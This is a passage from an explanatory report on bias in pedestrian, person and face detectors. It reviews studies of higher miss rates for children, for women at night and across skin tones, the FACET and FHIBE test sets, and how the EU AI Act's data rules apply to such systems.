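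Seven per cent of 589 is about 41 children, so a 7-point gap is about three children. All 33 results come from the same children, so a few who were hard to detect could have raised the miss rate of nearly every method. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) compares miss rates across methods, so it doesn't account for this. The photos also had only one annotator and didn't show driving situations.

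The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more children than the next-best method. Brandão concludes that a carmaker choosing a detector also chooses whose safety to favour, even if it considers only average accuracy.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li and colleagues provide much stronger evidence in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They labelled the people in street images by age, using CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, both filmed in European cities, and BDD100K. They treated EuroCity's day and night images as separate datasets, which gave them four datasets with 591 children and 19,524 adults in total.

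| Detector | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Gap in miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 points | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30.0 points | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 points | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 points | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.9 points | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 points | 1.3 |
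| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13.0 points | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 points | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 points | 1.8 |

The gap was statistically significant for every detector and in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. With 591 children, the margin of error on each detector's miss rate for children is about 4 points, well below any of these gaps.

CSP had the smallest gap, but it missed about 298 of the children, while Faster R-CNN missed 154.

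### After dark

Miss rates rose at night for everyone, and a gap between women and men appeared that was almost absent by day.

| Average of eight detectors | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |

All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six. With YOLOX, the miss rate was 14.5% for women and 10.0% for men. Within EuroCity Persons, seven detectors missed women significantly more often at night, while at most one showed a significant difference between the sexes by day, so the use of different datasets is unlikely to be the only reason the results differ between day and night.

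The cause is unclear. Women are shorter on average by day too, but height could still matter if poor light makes small figures disproportionately harder to find. Clothing is another possible cause. Comparing men and women whose bounding boxes have similar height and brightness would help separate these explanations.

The gap between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night. Both exceed the overall gap of 20.1 points because the adults appeared at night more often. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults were in night images, compared with 12% of the children (71 of 591). If children had appeared at night as often as adults, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

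Li and colleagues also report that three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, but the average gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3 points). The miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the images showed only 20 children, too few to detect most gaps reliably.

They suggest brightening images and increasing their contrast before detection, but didn't test this. Their results offer little support for increasing contrast, since the age gap was about 18 points at both the highest and the lowest contrast. Brightening an image also can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

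### Are there too few children in the training data?

Brandão points out that only 18% of people in France, where the INRIA dataset was made, were under 15, and that children are often in school when researchers take street photos. A detector trained on such images gets many more examples of adults than of children.

Li and colleagues tested whether the imbalance affected their result by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test set. The gap remained at about 21 points, so it doesn't depend on having so many adults in the test. The experiment didn't test the effect of the training data, because the detectors hadn't changed.

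In *Age Should Not Matter* (2022), Kogure, Watabe and colleagues relabelled the INRIA dataset, counting people under 15 as children, and used it to train a single-stage detector called SSD. They then added mirror images of the children to the training set.

In two of three training settings, the miss rate for children stayed at 19.2%, while the rate for adults fell by more than a percentage point. In the third, the rate fell from 17.3% to 15.4% for children and from 13.1% to 10.7% for adults. The gap widened in all three settings, and the researchers concluded that the number of children in the data wasn't directly relevant.

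That conclusion is too strong because a mirror image gives a child more weight in training but adds no new child, clothing or posture. The test was also small. The reported miss rates fit a test set of 52 children, so the fall from 17.3% to 15.4% means that one fewer child was missed.

Another of their experiments suggests that balanced training data may matter after all. They trained SSD on a smaller set with equal numbers of child and adult boxes. At the standard image size, the gap was 1.3 to 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 to 5.8 points with the unbalanced set. The detector missed between zero and two fewer children, and the gap narrowed partly because it missed slightly more adults.

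### Small boxes

Children are smaller than adults, and smaller figures give a detector less visual information. Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes of both children and missed pedestrians were mostly small. This fits the explanation that detectors miss children more often because of their size, but doesn't test it, because something else could make children hard to detect at any size.

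SSD resizes every image to a fixed square, normally 300 by 300 pixels, which can erase detail from small figures. To test the effect of this resizing, Kogure and colleagues tried squares of 150, 300 and 600 pixels, using the balanced training set.

| Training setting | Gap at 150 pixels | Gap at 300 pixels | Gap at 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| B | 6.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
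| C | 7.1 points | 2.6 points | 2.0 points |

The gap in miss rate was smallest with the largest images in all three settings. This is the most direct evidence that size contributes to the gap, although the largest drop in the miss rate for children, from 21.2% to 15.4%, again reflected only three children out of 52.

Size may not be the only cause. Most of the methods in Brandão's comparison missed children more often than adults, even though INRIA contains few small figures. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues report in *Pedestrian Detection* that half of the people in INRIA's test photos were at least 279 pixels tall and only a tenth were under 139. In their own video, filmed from a car in Los Angeles, the median height was 48 pixels.

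### Posture and a test on larger figures

Brandão also suggests that children are harder to detect because they run, sit and bend down more than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested the effect of posture on a much larger set of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Every pedestrian was more than 60 pixels tall, and annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows. The researchers used these points to sort people by posture and compared miss rates for eight detectors. The results below use a confidence threshold of 0.25, at which the average miss rate was 22.5%.

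| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Average gap in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Knees bent or legs apart | 6.8 points |
| Both elbows fairly straight | At least one elbow strongly bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |

The leg result conflicts with part of Brandão's suggestion, because a running child has bent knees and spread legs, which made pedestrians easier to detect. The study didn't categorize sitting or crouching separately, so those postures could still be a problem. The results for side views are more worrying, because a driver usually sees a crossing child from the side.

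The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. A parked car usually hides a person's lower body first, and it hides a larger share of a child than of an adult.

To check whether body size explained the posture gaps, the researchers repeated the analysis using only people at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. Every gap kept its direction. The leg gap changed by 0.11 points, and no posture gap changed by more than 1.42 points.

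The posture gaps therefore don't depend on including small figures. But the people above 110 pixels still varied in height, so the comparison didn't fully control for size. The images also had no age labels, so the study can't show whether children would be missed more often than adults of the same pixel height.

Li and colleagues have released the age labels for their images, so a regression could predict each miss from age, box height, occlusion and lighting. If age still predicted misses with the other factors held constant, small boxes couldn't fully explain why detectors miss children more often.

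### Adult height as a proxy feature

A detector may also be tuned to adult proportions. On flat ground, people whose feet are on the same row of pixels are about the same distance from the camera, so a detector can learn how tall a pedestrian usually looks at each row. A child would then look too short to be a pedestrian at that distance.

Yuan, Stathaki and Ren (2024), in *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection*, built this expectation into a filter that removes false alarms. It compares each predicted box with the average pedestrian height at that row and keeps the box if

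|box height ÷ average height − 1| ≤ limit

They used a limit of 0.5 on CityPersons. If the average corresponds to a person 1.70 metres tall, a box for a 1.00-metre child differs from it by 41% and passes, while a box for a 0.80-metre toddler differs by 53% and fails. The full method also accepts a box that fits the average at a nearby row, so it could still keep the toddler's box.

Yuan and colleagues chose the limit by checking that the filter removed few real pedestrians. Children make up only about 5% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled in CityPersons, so removing several toddlers would barely affect such a check. Adding the height rule to a filter based on where people can stand lowered the average miss rate on clearly visible pedestrians only slightly, from 10.42% to 10.28%.

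Ordinary detectors may learn a similar rule from their training data. Yuan and colleagues found that the filter helped two-stage detectors less than single-stage ones. They suggest that two-stage detectors had already learned typical box heights. This is only indirect evidence of a proxy feature, because two-stage detectors also had fewer false alarms for the filter to remove.

Comparing children and adults with the same pixel height would also help. The child would be closer to the camera, with feet lower in the picture, so a detector that relied on adult height would still tend to give the child a lower score.

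Some detectors also give every box the proportions of an adult. CSP predicts a person's height and calculates the width from a fixed ratio, for which Dollár and colleagues recommend 0.41. If a crouching child's true box is 60 pixels tall and 50 wide, a CSP box of the right height would be about 25 pixels wide. The IoU would be 0.49, so the child would count as missed. Some tests avoid this by giving the true boxes the same ratio. The fixed ratio is unlikely to explain most of the age gap, because CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors.

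### Children left out of the test

Most of these miss rates cover only a "reasonable subset" of pedestrians, usually those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Li and colleagues used such a rule because annotators can judge age and sex more confidently on larger, clearer figures. Brandão did so to keep very small boxes from distorting the comparison.

The testers ignore everyone outside the subset. Under the procedure Dollár and colleagues describe, a detector isn't penalized for missing an ignored person or for drawing a box around one.

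The rule applies the same cutoff to everyone, so it excludes children at shorter distances than adults. A person's height in pixels is the focal length times their real height, divided by the distance. The table compares an adult of 1.75 metres with a child of 1.10 metres standing side by side, using the focal length of the camera in the Los Angeles video, about 1,000 pixels.

| Distance | Adult's height | Child's height | Who counts in the test |
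|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 88 pixels | 55 pixels | Both |
| 25 m | 70 pixels | 44 pixels | Adult only |
| 30 m | 58 pixels | 37 pixels | Adult only |
| 35 m | 50 pixels | 31 pixels | Adult only |
| 40 m | 44 pixels | 28 pixels | Neither |

Between 22 and 35 metres, the score includes the adult but not the child. A detector that finds every such child in that range can therefore get the same score as one that finds none.

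The visibility rule has a similar effect. A wall 60 centimetres high hides about 34% of the adult and 55% of the child standing behind it, so the adult is still visible enough to count but the child isn't.

The rule removes distant children but keeps the adults beside them, so the 591 children in Li and colleagues' study were among the easier ones to detect. The gap between a child and an adult at the same distance is probably larger than 20 points.

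A camera with a longer focal length or more pixels would move the cutoff further away, but the cutoff could still exclude children at distances that matter for braking. According to *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a set of thermal images for driving research, US rules require vehicles travelling at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians at 50 metres or more. At that distance, a child one metre tall would be between about 12 and 23 pixels tall in the paper's three camera setups, so a 50-pixel rule would exclude the child in all three.

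### Lidar and repeated images

Brandão acknowledges that results from single photos may not carry over to real vehicles. Many automated vehicles also use lidar, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian repeatedly as the car approaches.

Repeated images help less when they share whatever caused the first miss, as repeated login attempts do in exam software. The child appears larger as the car approaches, but may become large enough to detect too late. Suppose a detector can find only people who appear at least 50 pixels tall. With the camera in the example, it would find the adult at 35 metres and the child at 22. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 13 metres between those points in just under a second.

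Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, but a child's smaller body reflects fewer laser pulses. Brandão warns that lidar training data may also contain too few children.

*Zeus* (2020) describes a university team's research car, which had both lidar and cameras and competed in a student driving contest. In one test, the car detected a child-sized dummy only within 15 metres, which the team attributed to the dummy's size and position on the road. It detected the next pedestrian from more than 40 metres away. These were different situations in a single run, so they can't establish an age gap, but they show that lidar doesn't guarantee early detection of a child.

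### Child dummies in tests of new cars

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, tests complete vehicles with adult and child dummies. Much of the objection about single photos doesn't apply to these tests, because the car can use all its sensors and as many images as it needs. The tests measure whether the car brakes in time and, if it doesn't, how fast it hits the dummy.

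Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses a child dummy in one pedestrian scenario. The dummy crosses from behind two parked vehicles at 5 km/h, by day and at night, while the test car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. The other pedestrian scenarios use an adult dummy and include crossing from either side and walking along the road ahead. The child scenario is worth 2.5 of the 10 points available for pedestrians in these tests. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), a separate protocol, also lists the child dummy.

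The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at every combination of speed and impact position, and the laboratory checks only a sample. For the child scenario, it tests three randomly chosen combinations from the standard range and two more from the extended range by day, and the same numbers at night. If a result falls short of the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must succeed.

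A good result is evidence that a car can stop for a child who suddenly appears in the road. But the frontal tests can't measure the gap in detection between children and adults. The child always comes from behind parked cars, while the adult is unobstructed, so a worse result for the child could come from the shorter time in view. Testing both dummies with and without the parked cars, at the same speeds, would separate the effect of the pedestrian's size from that of the obstruction.

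## FACET and FHIBE: test sets built to compare groups

Driving datasets and photo collections rarely come with labels for skin tone or age, so most auditors have had to add them to images collected for other purposes. Meta's FACET, released in 2023, and Sony AI's FHIBE, released in 2025, are public test sets built specifically to compare groups. Sony's researchers ran the same four person detectors on both. All four did slightly better on people with the lightest skin in FACET, but clearly better on people with the darkest skin in FHIBE.

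### Existing photos and commissioned ones

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) built *FACET* from SA-1B, a large photo collection that Meta already had. They looked for people in 52 roles, mostly jobs and hobbies such as nurse or guitarist, by searching the captions for related words. They deliberately avoided using a detector or classifier, so, unlike Labeled Faces in the Wild, FACET doesn't leave out the faces that an older detector missed. Annotators then drew a box around each person in one of the roles and labelled 13 attributes, including hair type, headscarves, tattoos and lighting.

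Xiang, Andrews and colleagues commissioned the photos for FHIBE (*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, 2025). Outside companies recruited adults around the world to send in up to ten photos of themselves, including old ones. Participants signed a consent form and can withdraw their photos at any time and keep their payment. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time the task was estimated to take, and the median payment to people in the photos was 12 times that minimum.

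| | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 31,702 | 10,318 |
| People | About 50,000 | 1,981 |
| Source | Existing photo collection | Photos sent in by the people in them |
| Who supplied the group labels | Trained annotators | The people in the photos |
| Skin tone scale | Monk (10 tones) | Six colours matched to Fitzpatrick types |
| Boxes | Whole person | Face and whole person |
| Consent from the people pictured | No | Yes |
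| Photos from Africa | 3% (estimate) | 45% |
| Photos from Europe | 50% (estimate) | 4% |

### Perceived and self-reported labels

Meta had no contact with the people in FACET, so its annotators had to judge each person's age group, skin tone and "gender presentation" from the photo. The annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, partly because a person's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's.

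FACET records skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk. Gustafson and colleagues preferred it to the Fitzpatrick scale because it was designed for computer vision and distinguishes dark tones better. Three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring tones per person, to allow for lighting and uncertainty. Most people therefore count in several groups, and the ten groups have about 134,000 entries for 50,000 people. This overlap makes results for neighbouring tones look more alike than they would if each person counted once. Skin tone is marked "unknown" for 37% of the people.

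FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and hair type. They also chose their skin tone from six colours, once for their natural skin and once for how it looked in the photo. When Sony's reviewers judged about 500 of the photos, they agreed with the label for apparent skin tone only about half the time, according to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Some of the six colours are very similar, so many of the disagreements may be between adjacent colours.

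Apparent skin tone is more useful for explaining why a detector missed someone, because the detector receives only pixels. Self-reported ancestry or natural skin tone is better for working out whom the misses affect, because it doesn't change with the lighting.

Self-reports can also be false. Some participants appeared to have submitted other people's photos for money, and Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched the web for photos of 400 of the remaining people, found 14 of those people online, and removed them too. At that rate, there would be about 55 more among the people they didn't check. The excluded images more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, so the checks further shrank some of FHIBE's smaller groups.

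### Looser boxes again

Gustafson and colleagues used FACET to test a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO. They counted every person box the detector returned, regardless of confidence score, so a product with a confidence threshold would miss more people than these figures suggest.

| Monk tone | Recall, IoU 0.5 | Recall, IoU 0.75 | Recall, average of IoUs 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 98.4% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
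| 5 | 98.2% | 82.6% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.5% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 97.3% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| 10 (darkest) | 96.5% | 80.4% | 72.6% |

The gap in recall between the lightest and darkest tones was 1.9 points at an IoU of 0.5 and 4.6 points at 0.75. Wilson and colleagues saw the same pattern among pedestrians. FACET supports their finding with data on far more people, though its gap is smaller.

At an IoU of 0.5, recall barely changes between tones 1 and 8, then drops for the two darkest. The miss rate was 1.6% for tone 1 and 3.5% for tone 10. An audit that compared only the lighter and darker halves of the scale would have found a gap of less than 0.2 points, because tones 9 and 10 make up only about an eighth of the data in the darker half.

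To see whether hair contributed, Gustafson and colleagues compared tones 1 to 3 with tones 8 to 10 within each hair type.

| Hair | IoU 0.5, lighter | IoU 0.5, darker | IoU 0.75, lighter | IoU 0.75, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coily | 98.2% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 80.9% |
| Dreadlocks | 97.9% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Bald | 99.0% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Straight | 98.4% | 99.1% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
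| Curly | 98.5% | 99.2% | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Wavy | 98.6% | 99.1% | 85.5% | 84.8% |

At an IoU of 0.75, the gap was 6 to 10 points for people with coily hair, dreadlocks or no hair, and at most about a point for people with other hair types. Hair type can't be the whole explanation, because results still differed among people with the same hair type.

The paper describes a 50-fold increase in the gap for dreadlocks between the two IoUs, which is misleading because the gap at 0.5 was only 0.2 points and favoured darker-skinned people. The published percentages are also consistent with a group of only 96 lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks, in which each person would account for about one percentage point.

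At an IoU of 0.5, the detector found darker-skinned people slightly more often for every hair type except bald. Its overall recall was still lower for the darkest tones, which is hard to explain unless it did worse on people whose hair type annotators couldn't label, perhaps because of a hat or helmet. Some of the skin tone gap may therefore come from how much of a person is visible.

### Why the two sets disagree about skin tone

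The table gives the recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, of the four person detectors that Xiang and colleagues ran on both sets. All four were trained on COCO. Deformable DETR and DDOD are newer than Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | FACET, lightest | FACET, darkest | FHIBE, lightest | FHIBE, darkest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 83% | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
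| Deformable DETR | 85% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| DDOD | 82% | 81% | 88% | 93% |

Recall is 1 to 2 points higher for the lightest skin than for the darkest in FACET, but 3 to 5 points higher for the darkest in FHIBE. FHIBE's lightest group has only 533 images, perhaps of about 90 people. But a simple bias toward light or dark skin can't explain both results.

Xiang and colleagues looked for other explanations by using FHIBE's other labels to predict each detector's score on an image. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find the labels that best predicted the score. They then fitted a single decision tree to see whether each of those labels raised or lowered the score.

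An important factor for Faster R-CNN was the number of visible keypoints (33 marked body points, such as elbows and ankles), and it did better when a photo showed more of them. Among photos with many visible keypoints, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. They concluded that most of the gap came from photos in which part of the body was hidden.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. A subset has fewer people, so a real gap can remain but no longer be statistically significant. Fully visible people are also easy to detect, which leaves less room for a gap. The analysis covers only FHIBE. FACET has no keypoints, but its label for how much of each person is visible would allow a rougher version of the same check.

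Differences between countries offer some support for this explanation. Programs outlined people best in photos from Angola and worst in photos from Morocco. The Angolan photos showed a median of 30 keypoints, compared with 25 in the Moroccan ones, and the people in them stood closer to the camera. If many of FHIBE's darker-skinned participants sent in such photos, detectors would do better on them for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

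### How large is a skin tone gap compared with a hug?

The supplement also ranks many attributes by how much they matter, using

disparity = 1 − (median score of the worst group ÷ median score of the best group)

For Faster R-CNN, the disparity was 30% between people hugging and people photographed alone, 20% between swimming and standing, and 10% between the worst and best skin tones. In hugging photos, the two people's boxes had a median overlap of about half, so non-maximum suppression may delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's. DETR and Deformable DETR don't use that step and had smaller disparities for hugging, but these were still 10% and 20%, so the step is probably not the only cause.

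The smaller disparities need caution because the scores are coarse. If a photo shows one person, its score is the share of ten IoU cut-offs that the detector's box meets, so it can only be a multiple of 0.1. Medians of 1.0 and 0.9 give a disparity of 10%, and medians of 0.9 and 0.8 give 11%. The skin tone result for Faster R-CNN therefore looks like a single step of 0.1. The face detector RetinaFace had an equally small disparity, 11%, between photos taken in October and February. The month itself can't plausibly make a face harder to find, so it must stand in for something else about the photos.

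### Bald heads and face detection

FHIBE also has boxes around faces, which FACET lacks. Xiang and colleagues used them to test RetinaFace and the older MTCNN. The table again gives recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Group in FHIBE | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Skin type VI (darkest) | 63% | 80% |
| Skin type II | 72% | 80% |
| Skin type I (lightest) | 68% | 80% |
| African ancestry | 64% | 80% |
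| Asian ancestry | 71% | 80% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 69% | 80% |
| Aged 60 and over | 64% | 77% |
| Uses "she" | 69% | 81% |
| Uses "he" | 66% | 79% |

MTCNN's recall was 9 points lower for the darkest skin than for type II skin, while RetinaFace's was the same for both. As with the travel kiosks, the size of the gap depended heavily on the detector. Some of MTCNN's lower overall recall may come from box style, because FHIBE's annotators drew face boxes in the style of WIDER FACE, which RetinaFace was trained on.

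Both detectors did better on women, as in WIDER-FAIR and F2LA. In the error analysis for RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was a significant factor. Xiang and colleagues then looked at the photos and found that men with no visible hair were often bald, while women with no visible hair were usually wearing something that fitted closely around the face. This left a clear outline, which seemed to make detection easier.

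In the kiosk study, by contrast, head coverings made failure much more likely, but only with older detectors, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

A bald head could also lower the score without causing a miss. FHIBE's face boxes stop at the top of the forehead, which is harder to locate without a hairline. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 130 tall, and the detector's box matches it but extends 30 pixels further up the scalp, the IoU is 130 ÷ 160, or 0.81, which meets seven of the ten cut-offs. The face then counts as 70% found, although any user would say the detector had found it. Comparing recall for bald and other men using only the 0.5 cut-off would help separate loose boxes from real misses.

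If baldness does cause misses, adding more photos of men to the training data would help only if enough of them were bald. The main advantage of FHIBE's detailed labels is that they help researchers notice this. Labels for sex alone would have led them to add photos of men without regard to baldness.

### When the lighting changes someone's group

Skin tone groups can change even when the people and photos stay the same. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, showed this with a program that labels facial expressions. They sorted the same web photos into light, medium and dark groups by two methods, both of which calculate skin colour from the pixels. The first is the individual typology angle:

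angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

L* is lightness and b* measures how yellow or blue the colour is. An angle below 30° counts as dark and one above 55° as light. The second method sorts mainly by L*, with dark below 37 and light above 67, and uses hue to reclassify some brown tones as dark.

Suppose a person's skin has an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 in one photo. The angle is 40°, so both methods put them in the medium group. In a slightly dimmer photo, L* falls to 58 while b* stays the same. The angle drops to 24°, so the first method now puts them in the dark group, while the second still puts them in the medium group. Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs rather than the formulas. At that b*, the first method counts anyone with an L* below about 60 as dark.

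The choice of grouping method greatly affected the results. When the same program labelled someone in the dark group as surprised, it was right 83% of the time under the first method and 12% under the second. The second method put only 52 of the 2,864 test photos in the dark group, spread over eight expressions, so moving a few photos into or out of the group could change a result substantially.

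Cabanas and colleagues argue that the second method sorts people more reliably, but they had no measurements of the people's actual skin to check it against. They also cropped the faces with MTCNN, the detector that did worst on dark skin in FHIBE, so it may have kept some darker faces out of the comparison.

A scale that runs only from light to dark also leaves out hue. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) measured both lightness and hue and found that common image datasets overrepresent light, reddish skin and underrepresent dark, yellowish skin. An audit that recorded only lightness wouldn't show whether a detector did worse on one hue.

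FACET and FHIBE each let a tester partly check whether lighting explains a gap between skin tones. According to Pathiraja and colleagues, FACET's annotators labeled each person as well lit, dimly lit, underexposed or overexposed, so a tester can compare skin tones among well-lit people only. In FHIBE, a tester can compare results by natural skin tone with results by apparent skin tone. If a gap appears only for apparent skin tone, lighting is a likely cause.

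### People without a label

Testers can't use either set, as released, to measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users. FACET has no label for disability or wheelchairs, and it includes a box around a wheelchair user only if that person is in one of the 52 roles. FHIBE's participants could report difficulty walking, but Sony publishes only totals for disability to protect their privacy, so testers can't tell which photos show the people who reported it. Even if they could, difficulty walking wouldn't identify wheelchair users.

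Detectors may miss wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors missed pedestrians far more often when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, and a wheelchair can hide all three. Sony's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) allows users to add their own labels if they mark them as additions, so someone could label the visible wheelchairs in FHIBE, although there may be too few to measure a miss rate.

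FHIBE is more useful for studying facial differences, because participants reported scars, burns, birthmarks and growths. RetinaFace's median score was 11% lower for people with scars than for people wearing make-up. This gap could again be a single step, and the two groups probably differ in age and sex. FHIBE's list has no entry for facial paralysis or a cleft lip, and every photo had to show at least three identifiable facial landmarks. Sony also excluded adults whose disability or illness could significantly impair their ability to protect themselves from abuse.

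Both sets also lack a separate group for children. FHIBE includes only adults, and FACET's youngest group covers everyone who looks under 25. A detector could do well on both sets by finding young adults, even if it missed young children.

### Small groups, easy photos and strict terms

Dividing FHIBE by pronoun, age group, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups. The median group has nine images, which may show only one or two people. Xiang and colleagues limited their comparisons to groups of at least ten people, but the results still varied a lot between detectors. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin, while MTCNN did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type. FACET has more people, but annotators placed only 95 of them outside the categories of male and female.

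Making FHIBE's groups larger would be expensive. Sony collected 28,703 photos for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but published only 10,318. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855. Each published photo therefore cost about $30, or $74 including the $450,000 spent on quality checks, legal work and the data platform. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 staff.

FHIBE's photos are also easier than many that a detector has to handle. They show one or two people, usually near the camera and the centre of the picture, so FHIBE can't test how well a detector finds people in a crowd. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders, and about a tenth of the photos have some content removed this way. The researchers found that this had no significant effect on detection. Miss rates in ordinary use are likely to be higher than on FHIBE, so its recall figures are best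 used to compare groups.

The detectors in these comparisons are old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and DETR from 2020. Researchers still use FACET, but not always for detection. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used its 52 roles to test a method for reducing bias in models that link images with text. Such a test measures whether a model recognises a person's role, such as nurse, so it doesn't show whether a detector would find that person.

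Both licences forbid training on the sets, which keeps developers from training a detector on the photos that will later test it. FHIBE's licence makes an exception for tools that detect or reduce bias. When a participant withdraws, Sony replaces the photos with similar ones where it can, and users must delete the old version. This protects participants but prevents anyone from repeating an earlier audit on exactly the same images.

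FHIBE's terms also forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, for detecting suspicious behaviour, or for certain high-risk uses in settings such as education, work and immigration, according to Hutiri and Hoag. Exam proctoring software looks for suspicious behaviour in education, so the ban probably covers it, and it might also cover a face kiosk at a border. The restriction keeps participants' photos from helping to develop products they may object to, but it may also prevent auditors from using FHIBE to test some of the products whose misses have caused the most trouble.

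## What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 19795-10 require

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to test a detector on different groups and whether to publish the results. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require the makers of some products to look for gaps between groups and act on them. ISO/IEC 19795-10, a voluntary international standard from 2024, covers how to measure such gaps in biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits.

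### What Article 10 asks of the data

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, so the same face detector can fall under strict rules in one product and almost none in another. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system.

These datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the people, places and conditions for which the system is intended. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must keep track of where the data came from and how annotators labelled it. It must also check for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce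 them.

The rule about conditions is useful for detectors. A company that tested only on controlled enrolment photos, where even the kiosk study's Haar cascade did well, would struggle to show that its test set suited an airport.

But Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups and names no metric. "Sufficiently representative" is also ambiguous. A training set with the same mix of people as the product's users could meet that requirement and still give a small group very little weight in training. Giving each group an equal share of the training data doesn't guarantee equal results either, as the WIDER-FAIR experiment showed.

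Article 13 may be more useful to customers because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. This information would reveal a gap caused by the detector's design, such as a cascade's reliance on facial contrast, even if the training data were balanced.

Many products contain a free detector that somebody else trained. The Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires companies that supply components to give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs to comply, but it exempts most tools released under a free and open-source licence. The provider must still meet Article 10, which could be difficult with a detector like OpenCV's neural one, whose training data is poorly documented.

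### What applies in December 2026

Article 10 doesn't apply yet. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on weren't ready in time.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces, with medical and safety exceptions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
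| Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias | Applies; added in July 2026 |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as exam monitoring | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

A company may therefore already use sensitive data to look for bias, but the Act doesn't yet oblige it to look.

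A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption also covers later units of the same model if at least one unit was sold before then. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

This could discourage repairs. If replacing an old cascade with a neural detector counts as a significant change, a company that does so takes on all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that keeps the cascade avoids them.

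### Exam software, kiosks and cars

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, help show what the Act covers.

| System | High-risk? | Provision | Does Article 10 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam monitoring | Yes | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 3(d) | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
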